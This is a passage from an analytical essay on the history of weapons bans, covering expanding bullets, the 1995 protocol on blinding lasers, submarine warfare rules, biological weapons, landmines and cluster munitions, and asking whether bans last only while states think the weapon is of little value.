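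The statute of the International Criminal Court, adopted in 1998, copies the 1899 wording and makes the use of expanding bullets a war crime in wars between states. The American delegation did not object at the time. In 2010 the court's members agreed to extend the crime to civil wars. Parks attacked the proposal as a "back door", because the CCW requires consensus while the court's members could adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority. The adopted resolution is narrower than he feared. Its preamble says that a person commits the crime only by using the bullets to aggravate suffering uselessly, which could allow a soldier to use one to protect a hostage.

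### Substitutes, reputation or an easy rule?

The availability of substitutes best explains which bullets states were willing to ban. Governments refused to ban soft lead bullets in 1874, when they had nothing else, and have refused to ban bullets that turn over in the body, which they all use. They gave up using explosive bullets against people but kept them for use against aircraft. They accepted a ban on expanding bullets once most of them had stopped using them.

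For most armies, though, "substitute" may be too strong a word, because it implies that they wanted an expanding bullet. They generally preferred the jacketed bullet for its penetration and reliability. Because the ban required them to give up little, it has barely tested their willingness to comply.

Britain is the exception. For several years before its pointed bullet arrived in 1911, it went without a bullet it had called necessary and relied on one its own soldiers had criticized. Concern for its reputation is the most convincing explanation, especially on the Indian frontier, where the law did not apply and the enemy had even captured and fired some dum-dums, according to Hansard's *Dum Dum Bullets*. Britain's restraint is fairly weak evidence against the claim that a rule lasts only while the weapon seems of little use, because British forces still had magazine rifles, machine guns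 and artillery, and giving up one kind of bullet was unlikely to lose them a war.

The pointed bullet then made the ban easier for Britain to keep, though it is an unreliable substitute. It may turn over inside the body too late or not at all, and Parks describes British soldiers having to hit a man ten or more times with a modern thick-jacketed bullet before he stopped being a threat. It works worst at close quarters among civilians, where a jacketed bullet may fail to stop an attacker and then hit a bystander. The United States has decided that it may use hollow-points in those situations.

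## Were blinding lasers given up because they were worth little?

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the talks, calls this the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle. She leaves out the 1899 ban on gas shells, and American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. But no army had fielded blinding lasers in large numbers, so governments had to judge them mainly from prototypes.

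Watts suggests that states may have accepted the ban on blinding lasers because the weapons offered too little military advantage. The records from before the ban only partly support this explanation.

### How a laser blinds

The cornea and lens focus a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, where the light is about 100,000 times more concentrated and burns the tissue. This happens only with visible and near-infrared light, at wavelengths of roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres, because other wavelengths do not get through the front of the eye. A very short pulse can also cause a shock wave that bursts blood vessels, and the blood may spread through the eye and block vision. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), no medical treatment could reverse the damage.

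The centre of the retina is the worst place for a burn, because people use it to read and recognize faces. Light falls there when someone looks straight at its source. Binoculars increase the danger, since a pair that magnifies seven times can send up to 49 times (7²) as much light into the eye.

### What armies wanted from lasers

Armies had used laser rangefinders since the 1960s. A rangefinder measures distance by timing how long a pulse of laser light takes to bounce back from a target. A target designator marks a target with laser light for a bomb or missile to follow. Many of these devices used a wavelength, 1,064 nanometres, that could blind someone by accident.

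Armies also wanted lasers that could defeat the enemy's sights. The American Stingray, mounted on an armoured vehicle, swept the battlefield with a weak beam. Gun sights and cameras reflected a little of this light, which gave away their position, and Stingray then raised its power to overload the sensor. If the sensor was a camera with a screen, the enemy lost the picture without being blinded. Binoculars and telescopic sights had no electronic sensor, so the beam went straight into the user's eye.

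The US Army could therefore describe a laser as an anti-sensor weapon while knowing that it might blind people. In its 1994 legal review of the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser, the Army wrote that the beam might permanently blind a soldier using binoculars within 1,000 metres.

### What governments thought the lasers were worth

Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American laser weapon programmes, five of them dormant. Army studies in the early 1980s had called such lasers "highly effective force multipliers", meaning that they would let the same troops achieve more. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 but had not fully fielded any.

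| Laser | What it was | What happened to it before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stingray (United States) | 350-pound anti-sensor laser on an armoured vehicle | The army sent two to the Gulf War but never used them, and requested no money for the programme for 1996 |
| Dazer (United States) | Portable laser with a range of about a kilometre | Special operations forces kept a few prototypes |
| LCMS (United States) | 42-pound laser system on an M16 rifle | The army wanted about 2,500 and ordered 50 in August 1995 |
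| ZM-87 (China) | 73-pound laser on a tripod, advertised as injuring eyes at two to three kilometres | The state arms company Norinco offered it for sale in 1995 |
| Laser Dazzle Sight (Britain) | Ship's laser for dazzling attacking pilots | The navy fielded it in the early 1980s and later withdrew it |

Many American officers doubted that the lasers were worth having. A gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone, or how far he had missed by. To hit a sniper through a telescopic sight, the gunner apparently had to fire exactly along the sight's line of view. Stingray would only have disabled the sights of vehicles, while long-range guided weapons could destroy the vehicles themselves. In July 1995 the army acknowledged that it had no specific tactics or doctrine for laser weapons and that its statements of why it needed them were incomplete.

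That autumn the *Washington Post* reported that William Perry, the secretary of defence, had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. One of his officials, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Human Rights Watch also judged the lasers' utility to be very limited. Both had an interest in saying so, since Lodal was defending a decision Perry had already made and Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but the cancelled programmes and the army's own admission support their view.

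Other parts of the armed forces still wanted the lasers. The Marine Corps ranked its own anti-sensor laser fourteenth among the 29 kinds of equipment it most needed for close combat. The army signed its $16.8 million contract for the first LCMS rifles on 31 August 1995, one day before Perry announced his new policy.

American forces also feared other countries' lasers. The Pentagon warned in 1987 that Soviet forces might soon deploy battlefield lasers, at least for use against people. The Marines worried that an enemy could stop them from using their optical devices or even looking in the enemy's direction. In 1990 medical experts estimated that lasers might damage the eyesight of 25 to 50 percent of soldiers who fought without eye protection. *The Protocol On "Blinding Laser Weapons"* (Carnahan and Robertson, 1996) cites a 1989 agreement in which the superpowers set rules for using lasers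 near each other's forces in peacetime.

These fears make it harder to claim that the weapon seemed worthless. American forces relied heavily on pilots and optical sights, so they could lose more from the spread of blinding lasers than they gained from having them. Earl St Vincent had reasoned similarly about the submarine bomb in 1805. When the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS in October 1995, it said it hoped to stop the proliferation of "a new and dangerous weapon".

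There is much less evidence from other countries. In its sales leaflet, Norinco said that one of the ZM-87's major applications was to "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes. This shows that the company expected buyers, but not what Chinese commanders thought of the weapon. A source told Human Rights Watch that France had bought a Soviet battlefield laser and considered using it against snipers in Bosnia, but rejected the idea. Senior American officials therefore saw fairly little military use in blinding lasers, some parts of their armed forces saw more, and the views of China and Russia are largely unknown.

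### From science fiction to a treaty

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few interested governments objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care in developing new weapons.

American military lawyers then concluded in a legal memorandum that blinding soldiers with lasers was lawful (United States, 1988). They argued that lasers were more humane than shell fragments and bullets, which already blinded soldiers and often killed them as well. They also found it odd that the proposed rule would allow a laser aimed at a tank to blind a soldier riding on it, but would not allow the same laser to blind a soldier walking ten metres away.

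The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to examine such arguments. It replied, using figures on war wounds, that about 60 percent of casualties from ordinary weapons recovered completely and only about one in ten was permanently disabled. With a blinding laser, permanent disability would be the usual result, and no artificial eye could restore sight. Human Rights Watch added that in battle the choice would seldom be between blinding and killing, because a blinded soldier would be easier to kill. These replies answer the claim that lasers are more humane, but they don't resolve the oddity about the tank, which remained in the eventual treaty.

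In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas. The comparison gave readers a familiar picture of a weapon that hardly anyone had seen. It was imperfect because most men blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight, while laser victims would not. In May 1995 the ICRC said publicly that blinding as a method of warfare already broke the law. In *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, Carnahan calls this a "striking policy departure" for the organization.

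Governments were preparing a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of landmines, and Sweden persuaded them to leave room for new protocols. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of one on lasers. Only the United States opposed any such protocol, and because the CCW works by consensus, it could have blocked the ban.

Several events changed the American position that year:

1. In January the Pentagon sent experimental dazzling lasers to Somalia, but senior officials stopped their use at the last minute for "humane reasons". Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* links this episode to the Pentagon's review of its laser policy.
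2. In spring Norinco showed the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines. Officials who had expected such weapons only in the distant future now saw one for sale.
3. In May Human Rights Watch published its list of American programmes, several of them previously secret.
4. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Perry in support of a ban.
5. On 1 September Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and backed negotiations for a treaty.

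The lasers' low expected military value made the policy change easier, but it cannot explain the timing, since officers had doubted the lasers for years. Publicity and the prospect of foreign sales seem to have forced senior officials to decide whether the weapon was worth defending. Perry's statement also called other lasers "absolutely vital" to American forces, and his negotiators worked to protect them.

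### What Protocol IV bans

The CCW conference met in Vienna three weeks later and adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, also called Protocol IV, on 13 October 1995. It has four short articles:

- Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone.
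- Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with other lasers, including by training their troops.
- Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.
- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200, roughly the point at which someone must stand 20 feet away to see what others see from 200.

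The delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered a weapon that had blinding as one of several functions, the French understood it as "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded them to write the American meaning into the text, so a government cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second purpose. It can still say it designed the weapon for something else and blindness is a side effect.

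The ban also protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The Americans proposed this phrase to exclude lasers that attack optical systems. Article 1 may therefore not cover a laser designed to blind people only through binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that Article 3, which exempts "incidental" blinding, cannot excuse shining a laser at someone's binoculars, since the beam does nothing to the binoculars and blinds the person directly. That is a sensible reading of "incidental", but the exemption matters only if Article 1 covers the laser.

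The definition of blindness leaves another gap because doctors must measure vision "using both eyes". A marksman who loses the eye he uses for his telescopic sight, but sees well with the other, is not blind under Article 4. John Marshall, an expert on laser injuries who advised the delegates, told them that the 20/200 scale measures blur and is a poor test for a burned retina. Some delegations still insisted on a numerical threshold, one because its weapons designers needed it.

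Ten states wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol therefore has no inspectors, and a party may develop, make and store blinding lasers without violating it.

| Laser | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Rangefinder or target designator | Lawful, with precautions |
| Weapon built to blind soldiers' naked eyes | Use and transfer banned |
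| Laser that overloads cameras | Lawful, with precautions |
| Laser aimed at people using binoculars or telescopic sights | Disputed |
| Dazzler designed to impair sight temporarily | Lawful, with precautions |
| High-energy laser that burns through drones | Lawful, with precautions |

Within weeks of the conference, W. Hays Parks, who had also drafted the 1988 memorandum, proposed an even narrower reading of the ban in an American army memorandum. He argued that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that Perry rejected this in May 1996 and said the ban protected each soldier.

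### Dazzlers

A dazzler overwhelms the eye with glare, much as headlights do at night. Soldiers can use one to warn off a driver who keeps approaching a checkpoint and whom they might otherwise shoot. American forces used dazzlers in Iraq and Afghanistan.

A laser that dazzles people at a distance can injure someone closer to it. Lasrick's 2014 post on the website Slashdot, *How Governments Are Getting Around the UN's Ban On Blinding Laser Weapons*, quotes a warning that a light bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently damage eyes at 50. If the beam widens in proportion to distance, it is (300/50)², or 36, times as intense at the shorter range. A dazzler can avoid causing such injuries only by reducing its power when someone is near, or by having a beam wide enough to be safe up close.

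Human Rights Watch warned in 1995 that it might be impossible to build a laser that could dazzle but not blind. In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), its arms director said that new dazzlers could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". The American military disagreed, and The Army Lawyer (2006) published an article titled *Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons*. Dazzlers have let soldiers stop cars without firing, but some American soldiers in Iraq suffered eye injuries from their own side's devices.

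### Compliance since 1995

The protocol came into force in July 1998. China joined that year, Britain and Russia in 1999 and Israel in 2000. In January 1997 President Clinton asked the Senate to approve the protocol, according to the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), but the United States did not become a party until 2009. Watts counted 104 parties in July 2015 and listed Afghanistan, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and Syria among the states outside. Afghanistan joined in 2017, according to the treaty list on vLex.

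There is no well-documented case since 1995 of an army deliberately and permanently blinding enemy soldiers with lasers in war. The main allegations concern incidents outside open war:

- In 2003 American officers suspected that North Korea had aimed a Chinese-made ZM-87 at two American helicopters near the border with South Korea. The crews were unhurt, and North Korea was not a party.
- In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. China denied it.
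- In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of the crew of a Philippine vessel with a laser. China said its crew had used a hand-held laser to measure speed and a laser pointer to indicate direction.

None of these incidents clearly broke the protocol, which applies to armed conflict and covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. But they show that some forces are willing to risk damaging people's eyes by pointing lasers at them.

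In 2015 the Chinese army's newspaper described hand-held "blinding" laser weapons in Chinese service. "Blinding" may have meant dazzling people or disabling sensors. Even if it meant permanent blindness, China would have broken the protocol only by using the weapons in war or exporting them.

Most laser weapons fielded by 2026 attack machines. The US Navy has put ODIN, a laser that dazzles drones' cameras, on several destroyers, and a more powerful laser, HELIOS, on one. At the end of 2025 the Israeli army received its first Iron Beam, which burns through rockets, mortar shells and drones. Such a beam could blind anyone in its path, but it is not designed to blind people, so the protocol requires only precautions.

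### A successful ban or an untested one?

Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked "remarkably well to date". The best evidence is that the United States gave up a weapon the text might have allowed. The LCMS was officially an anti-sensor weapon, and the words "unenhanced vision" might have let the army keep it, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October 1995, before the conference had adopted the protocol. There were also signs that Norinco had taken the ZM-87 off the market. In 1997 Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* reported that the ban had slowed or redirected work on anti-sensor lasers, which armies valued more than blinding.

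Giving up blinding lasers was still a small loss. The senior officials who cancelled the LCMS had found little military support for blinding, and they kept their rangefinders, designators, dazzlers and the right to attack sensors. No party is known to have believed since then that it would gain much by breaking the ban. The ban is therefore untested under the definition used for the earlier cases, and that seems the better reading of its record so far.

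The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a test, since both sides are parties to the ban and their infantry often fight at close range. Small lasers are also much cheaper and lighter than they were in 1995. Yet neither army is known to have adopted blinding lasers. Respect for the law is a weak explanation for Russia's restraint, given the evidence that its troops regularly use tear gas in breach of another treaty. More likely, blinding lasers would add little. Much of the fighting depends on drones, whose pilots watch screens far from the front, and a laser that hits a drone's camera cannot hurt the pilot's eyes.

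The ban may have helped keep the weapon's perceived usefulness low. If the army had bought 2,500 LCMS rifles, soldiers would have worked out tactics for them and might have found uses that nobody expected in 1995. Price makes a similar argument about gas, but nobody can now check whether it holds for lasers.

A war could show whether blinding lasers have gone unused since 1995 because of the ban or because militaries saw little value in them. One side would need to have the lasers ready, and its commanders would need to have written that they expected a large gain from them, for instance against helicopter pilots or soldiers defending a city. Dazzlers and ordinary weapons would have to be poor substitutes, and the enemy would have to be unable to reply in kind, so that fear of retaliation could not explain restraint. If that side still refused to use the lasers, the ban would have held against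 a weapon its owner valued. If it began blinding people within weeks, low demand would look like the reason the lasers had gone unused before.

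## How do rules fare when the weapon's value was already known?

The bans on balloon bombing and gas shells both failed, but this is weak evidence about early rules if limits on familiar weapons fail just as often. Submarines, biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions can serve as a comparison group, because governments had fought with these weapons or tested them thoroughly before restricting them. The comparison is rough because there are only four cases and because governments that knew a weapon well still disagreed about its military value.

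| Weapon and rule | Belief at drafting | Later belief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936 | Deadly to merchant ships in 1917, though some navies now expected less of them | A leading means of strangling an island enemy | Still law, but the main submarine powers dropped it in war |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Of limited use, in the American view | Worth a huge secret programme, in the Soviet view | Still law, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
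| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Modest value, in the view of most who joined | Needed again, in the view of five neighbours of Russia | Five states left and Ukraine "suspended" the treaty |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Useful, but not worth the harm to civilians | Needed for deterrence, in Lithuania's view | One state left |

### Submarines

By long custom, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop it and check its papers. Before sinking it, the captain had to bring the people aboard to safety. On 1 February 1917 Germany ordered its submarines to sink ships around Britain without warning. In April the Allies and neutrals lost more than 850,000 tons of shipping, and Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that Britain could not go on fighting if such losses continued. Convoys reduced the losses, but every navy had seen how much damage submarines could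 do to trade.

At the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France refused because submarines were a cheap way to counter a stronger surface fleet. The powers settled for regulating their use. Under Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships. They could not sink a merchant ship before taking its passengers and crew to a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Most of the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, but this article had no time limit, and a protocol signed that November opened it to every state. Germany joined within weeks, and by 1939 nearly fifty states had accepted the rule.

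A submarine captain could hardly obey it against a defended enemy. His main protection was that nobody knew where he was, and the rule required him to give that up:

1. He had to surface near the merchant ship. One shell through the hull could stop a submarine from diving again, and many merchant ships carried guns.
2. He had to wait while his men checked the papers. Meanwhile the ship's radio operator could call for aircraft or destroyers.
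3. He had to find somewhere safe for the people aboard. The commonest German submarine had a crew of about 45, with no room for passengers and no men to spare to sail a captured ship to port.

If the ship was in a convoy, the escorts would attack him before he got through the first step.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states at first held back in using submarines, but stopped doing so once the practical difficulties became clear in wartime. This fits the First World War better than the treaty of 1930, whose negotiators already knew the difficulties. They may have signed partly because they expected less of the submarine by then. The British Admiralty trusted its new sonar and believed in 1937 that submarines could never again threaten Britain as they had in 1917. The American and Japanese navies planned to use theirs mainly against warships. It seems that governments can misjudge a weapon's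 value in the next war even when its record is well known.

The rule broke down quickly. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed 117 people. The submarine's captain had mistaken it for an armed ship, and Hitler had ordered his submarines to follow the rules. But the German navy gradually loosened those orders, and by the end of the year it had allowed its crews to attack most British merchant ships on sight and instructed them not to rescue survivors. Britain had meanwhile armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so Germany could argue that these ships had become part of the British war effort.

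The United States gave up the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, when its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt shows in *"Execute Against Japan"* (2009) that senior officers had planned this beforehand. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol. It did not base his sentence on those violations, because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way. No party had left the protocol, and it is still in force, so the rule passes two of the three tests of durability but fails the one on wartime conduct. As with night bombing, a force could have obeyed the rule only by giving up most of the attack.

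### Biological weapons

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since 1943 when President Nixon renounced the weapons on 25 November 1969. His advisers objected on military grounds that germs take days to work, depend on the weather, and may spread to the attacker's own side. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so the United States gained little from being able to retaliate with biological weapons.

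This was a judgement about what the weapons added to the American arsenal. American scientists had found in trials over the Pacific in the 1960s that one aircraft could probably infect people across a very large area. Such a weapon might appeal strongly to a country without nuclear bombs, and the United States stood to lose if poorer states acquired a cheap way to kill on that scale. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on these weapons, attributes the decision in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) to the weapons' low expected usefulness, worry about proliferation and public pressure over chemical weapons.

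The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its parties, now nearly 190, may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and expanded its own programme at about the same time. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drugs and vaccine business. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of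 the convention.

It is less clear what Soviet leaders hoped to gain. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how leading scientists persuaded the government that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating too. There is much less evidence of how generals meant to use the weapons in a war. The Soviet programme is therefore better evidence of high hopes, and perhaps fear, than of a settled military judgement. Nixon's low estimate of the weapons did not lower the Soviet one, and some in Moscow thought his announcement was a trick.

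Scharre and Lamberth still count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms agreements, while noting that some states have violated it. That is fair if success is judged by use, since no party to the ban is known to have used these weapons in battle since 1975. But for almost two decades the ban failed to end possession in the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme. The US State Department believes that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. This case supports Scharre and Lamberth's suggestion that formal verification may be needed for weapons a state can develop in secret.

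### The case that mines and cluster munitions were worth little

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire. In *Landmines*, the Congressional Research Service describes the mine's main tactical use as protecting troops from an enemy advance or pushing the attackers into an area where other weapons can hit them. Armies also lay them among anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from lifting the larger mines by hand.

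In *Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1996), the ICRC examined the military case for these mines using evidence from wars since 1940. It concluded that armies had rarely used them lawfully and that they had "little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities". Officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed the conclusions. In 2004, ten officers, one of them from Ukraine, told the ICRC that they still thought the study was valid.

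The ICRC wanted a ban, and it judged mines by whether they changed the outcome of a war. Few weapons of that size could pass this test, and a mine can delay an attack for hours without changing the outcome of the war. Canada led the campaign for a treaty. Almost two years after it gave up the mines, Friesen (1999) was still trying to work out for the Canadian defence department whether they had a significant effect on a modern battlefield.

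Even in the 1990s, states that expected to fight off a land invasion were the least convinced that mines were worth little. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States stayed out of the treaty because it said it needed mines in Korea. Russia and China stayed out too. Finland, which had planned to use mines along its border with Russia, joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million of them. Poland signed in 1997 but waited fifteen years to ratify.

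The treaty came about because Canada invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW and its consensus rule. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa. They gave up using, making, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines, but kept the right to use anti-vehicle mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

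Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. They can hit troops and vehicles spread over a wide area, so it was harder for campaigners to argue that they were useless. Campaigners had better evidence that some bomblets fail to explode and later kill civilians. *M85* (2007), a Norwegian and British study of a bomblet model with a self-destruct device, found that roughly one in ten had still failed to explode in Lebanon.

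The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in 2008, leaves armies a partial substitute for the weapons it bans. It does not cover a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. Several European armies had anti-tank artillery shells of this kind. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined. In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine older cluster shells, partly because ordinary shells were running short.

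### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted to quit the cluster-munition convention on 18 July 2024, by 103 votes to one with three abstentions. The government gave notice on 6 September, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In a *Statement of the President of the 12MSP* (2024), the convention's president called it the first withdrawal by any state from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

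The Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* (2024) notes that Lithuania had never owned or used cluster munitions. According to Report's *Lithuania leaves convention banning cluster munitions* (2024), Lithuania complained that the ban limited the combat power of its own forces and of allies operating on its territory. Its formal notice of withdrawal, circulated by the UN as *Lithuania* (2024), added that it had once hoped other states in the region would join too. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never did.

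The ICRC says more than 110 states remain bound by the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 members, a figure that seems to include states that signed but never ratified. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone.

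Five states then left the mine treaty. A state that withdraws must give the other member states its reasons, and the UN published these explanations in 2025 as *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*.

| State | Gave notice | Exit took effect | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Worse security, and the "assumption" that mines could do much to slow an invasion |
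| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A changed region, and a gain in defence that "cannot be replaced by alternative solutions" |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The Russian threat, and mines' power to hold up invaders and wear down their discipline |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The need to be ready for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | A "grave disadvantage" against enemies who could exploit its restraint |

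Ukraine could not leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines during the war, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. It instead announced that it had suspended the treaty from 17 July 2025. The one-sentence announcement, recorded in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), gives no military reasons. Ukraine's foreign ministry had argued in June that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when the country joined. In *Legality and Reality*, Delval and Rogers (2026) find that argument hard to sustain, because the treaty exists to restrain armies in war. The other parties rejected the suspension in December 2025. Delval and Rogers write that Ukraine had already used anti-personnel mines intensively, and in late 2024 the United States had promised to supply more.

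The clause that holds a state to the treaty in wartime has the opposite effect to the balloon ban's five-year limit. It stopped Ukraine from leaving lawfully when it most wanted to, but it also gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave while they were at peace. Delval and Rogers think this helps explain why those neighbours left in 2025.

Abramson counted 166 parties to the treaty before the exits, and Global Rift counted 162 in December 2026. Only five states had withdrawn by then, which would leave 161 parties, so another state has probably joined. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, and the Baltic states intend to lay theirs only if fighting starts. The United States, which is still outside the treaty, loosened its policy in December 2025 to let commanders use mines anywhere in the world, provided the mines are designed to deactivate later.

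Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot account for that total, because the first took effect four days before the year ended.

### Did the mine change, or the threat?

The mines had changed little since 1997. Some newer ones destroy themselves after a set time, though not reliably. But governments had new evidence from Ukraine, where Russia built a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields, trenches and obstacles. Delval and Rogers credit the line with a significant role in stopping Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

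But that evidence covers all landmines, as they acknowledge, including anti-vehicle mines, which are lawful. The five governments needed to know how much anti-personnel mines add to a minefield that already has anti-vehicle mines, and their notices include no measurement of this. Estonia itself called its view an assumption. Two ICRC specialists, Tollefsen and Evans, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology has made anti-personnel mines considerably less relevant.

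The threat had clearly changed. Latvia said the region's security was fundamentally different from when it joined the landmine ban treaty in 2005. Poland told the other parties in June 2025 that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". Disarmament had been just as one-sided when Poland ratified the treaty in 2012, because Russia had never joined, but by 2025 Poland thought a Russian attack much more likely. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the United States had also hinted it might attach conditions to defending its allies.

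A mine's value depends partly on the threat, since an army that expects to hold a long land border has more use for mines than one preparing for peacekeeping abroad. The new threat therefore raised the mine's perceived utility, even though the evidence about its performance stayed thin. Leaving the treaty may also have had some value in itself. Delval and Rogers argue that the public announcements help to deter Russia, and a government can want that effect without thinking highly of the mine.

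Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its border is short and in the far north, so it may need mines less than Finland does. But its government also said it wanted to preserve the stigma against mines, which suggests that a greater threat does not by itself determine whether a country leaves.

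## How much of a rule's survival does perceived usefulness explain?

Most weapons rules have stayed in force long after armies changed their minds about how useful the weapon was. But armies have been much less willing to obey these rules in war once they expected a large gain from breaking them. Each row of the table pairs a rule with the period when it was under the most strain.

| Rule and test | Expected value at drafting | Expected value when tested | Permitted substitute | Could the enemy reply in kind? | Clear line? | Outcome: text; parties; conduct |
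|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868; air combat from 1914 | Low against people | High against aircraft | Poor against aircraft | Yes | Yes | In force; stayed; airmen ignored it |
| Balloon bombing, 1899; renewal in 1907 | Low for the moment | Rising | Artillery, within its range | Yes, among air powers | Yes | Expired; air powers refused renewal; no test in war |
| Bombing of towns, 1907; 1939–41 | Uncertain | Very high | None for Britain after France fell | Yes | No | In force; stayed; partial restraint, then collapse |
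| Gas shells, 1899; 1915 | Unsettled | Hopeful but unproven | High explosive, in short supply | Yes, within months | No, it left out cylinders | In force; stayed; both sides broke it |
| Gas, 1925; Europe, 1939–45 | Useful | High at some moments | Partial | Yes | Yes | In force; stayed; armies kept it in battle |
| Gas, 1925; Ethiopia and Iran | Useful | High against unprotected troops | Partial | Hardly | Yes | In force; stayed; Italy and Iraq broke it |
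| Expanding bullets, 1899; wars since | High in Britain, low elsewhere | Some in Britain, low elsewhere | Jacketed bullets | Usually | Yes | In force; stayed; armies mostly kept it |
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936; 1939–45 | Lower than in 1917 | Very high | Poor | In part | Yes | In force; stayed; main users broke it |
| Biological weapons, 1972; Cold War | Low in Washington, high in Moscow | The same | Nuclear weapons | Moscow suspected so | Yes, but no inspectors | In force; stayed; no known battlefield use by a party, secret Soviet programme |
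| Tear gas in war, 1993; Ukraine | Modest | Higher in trench fighting | Partial | Yes, at a political cost | Yes | In force; stayed; Russian troops broke it |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997; since 2022 | Modest for most parties | High near Russia | Anti-vehicle mines, in part | Russia never joined | Yes | In force; five left; Ukraine used them |
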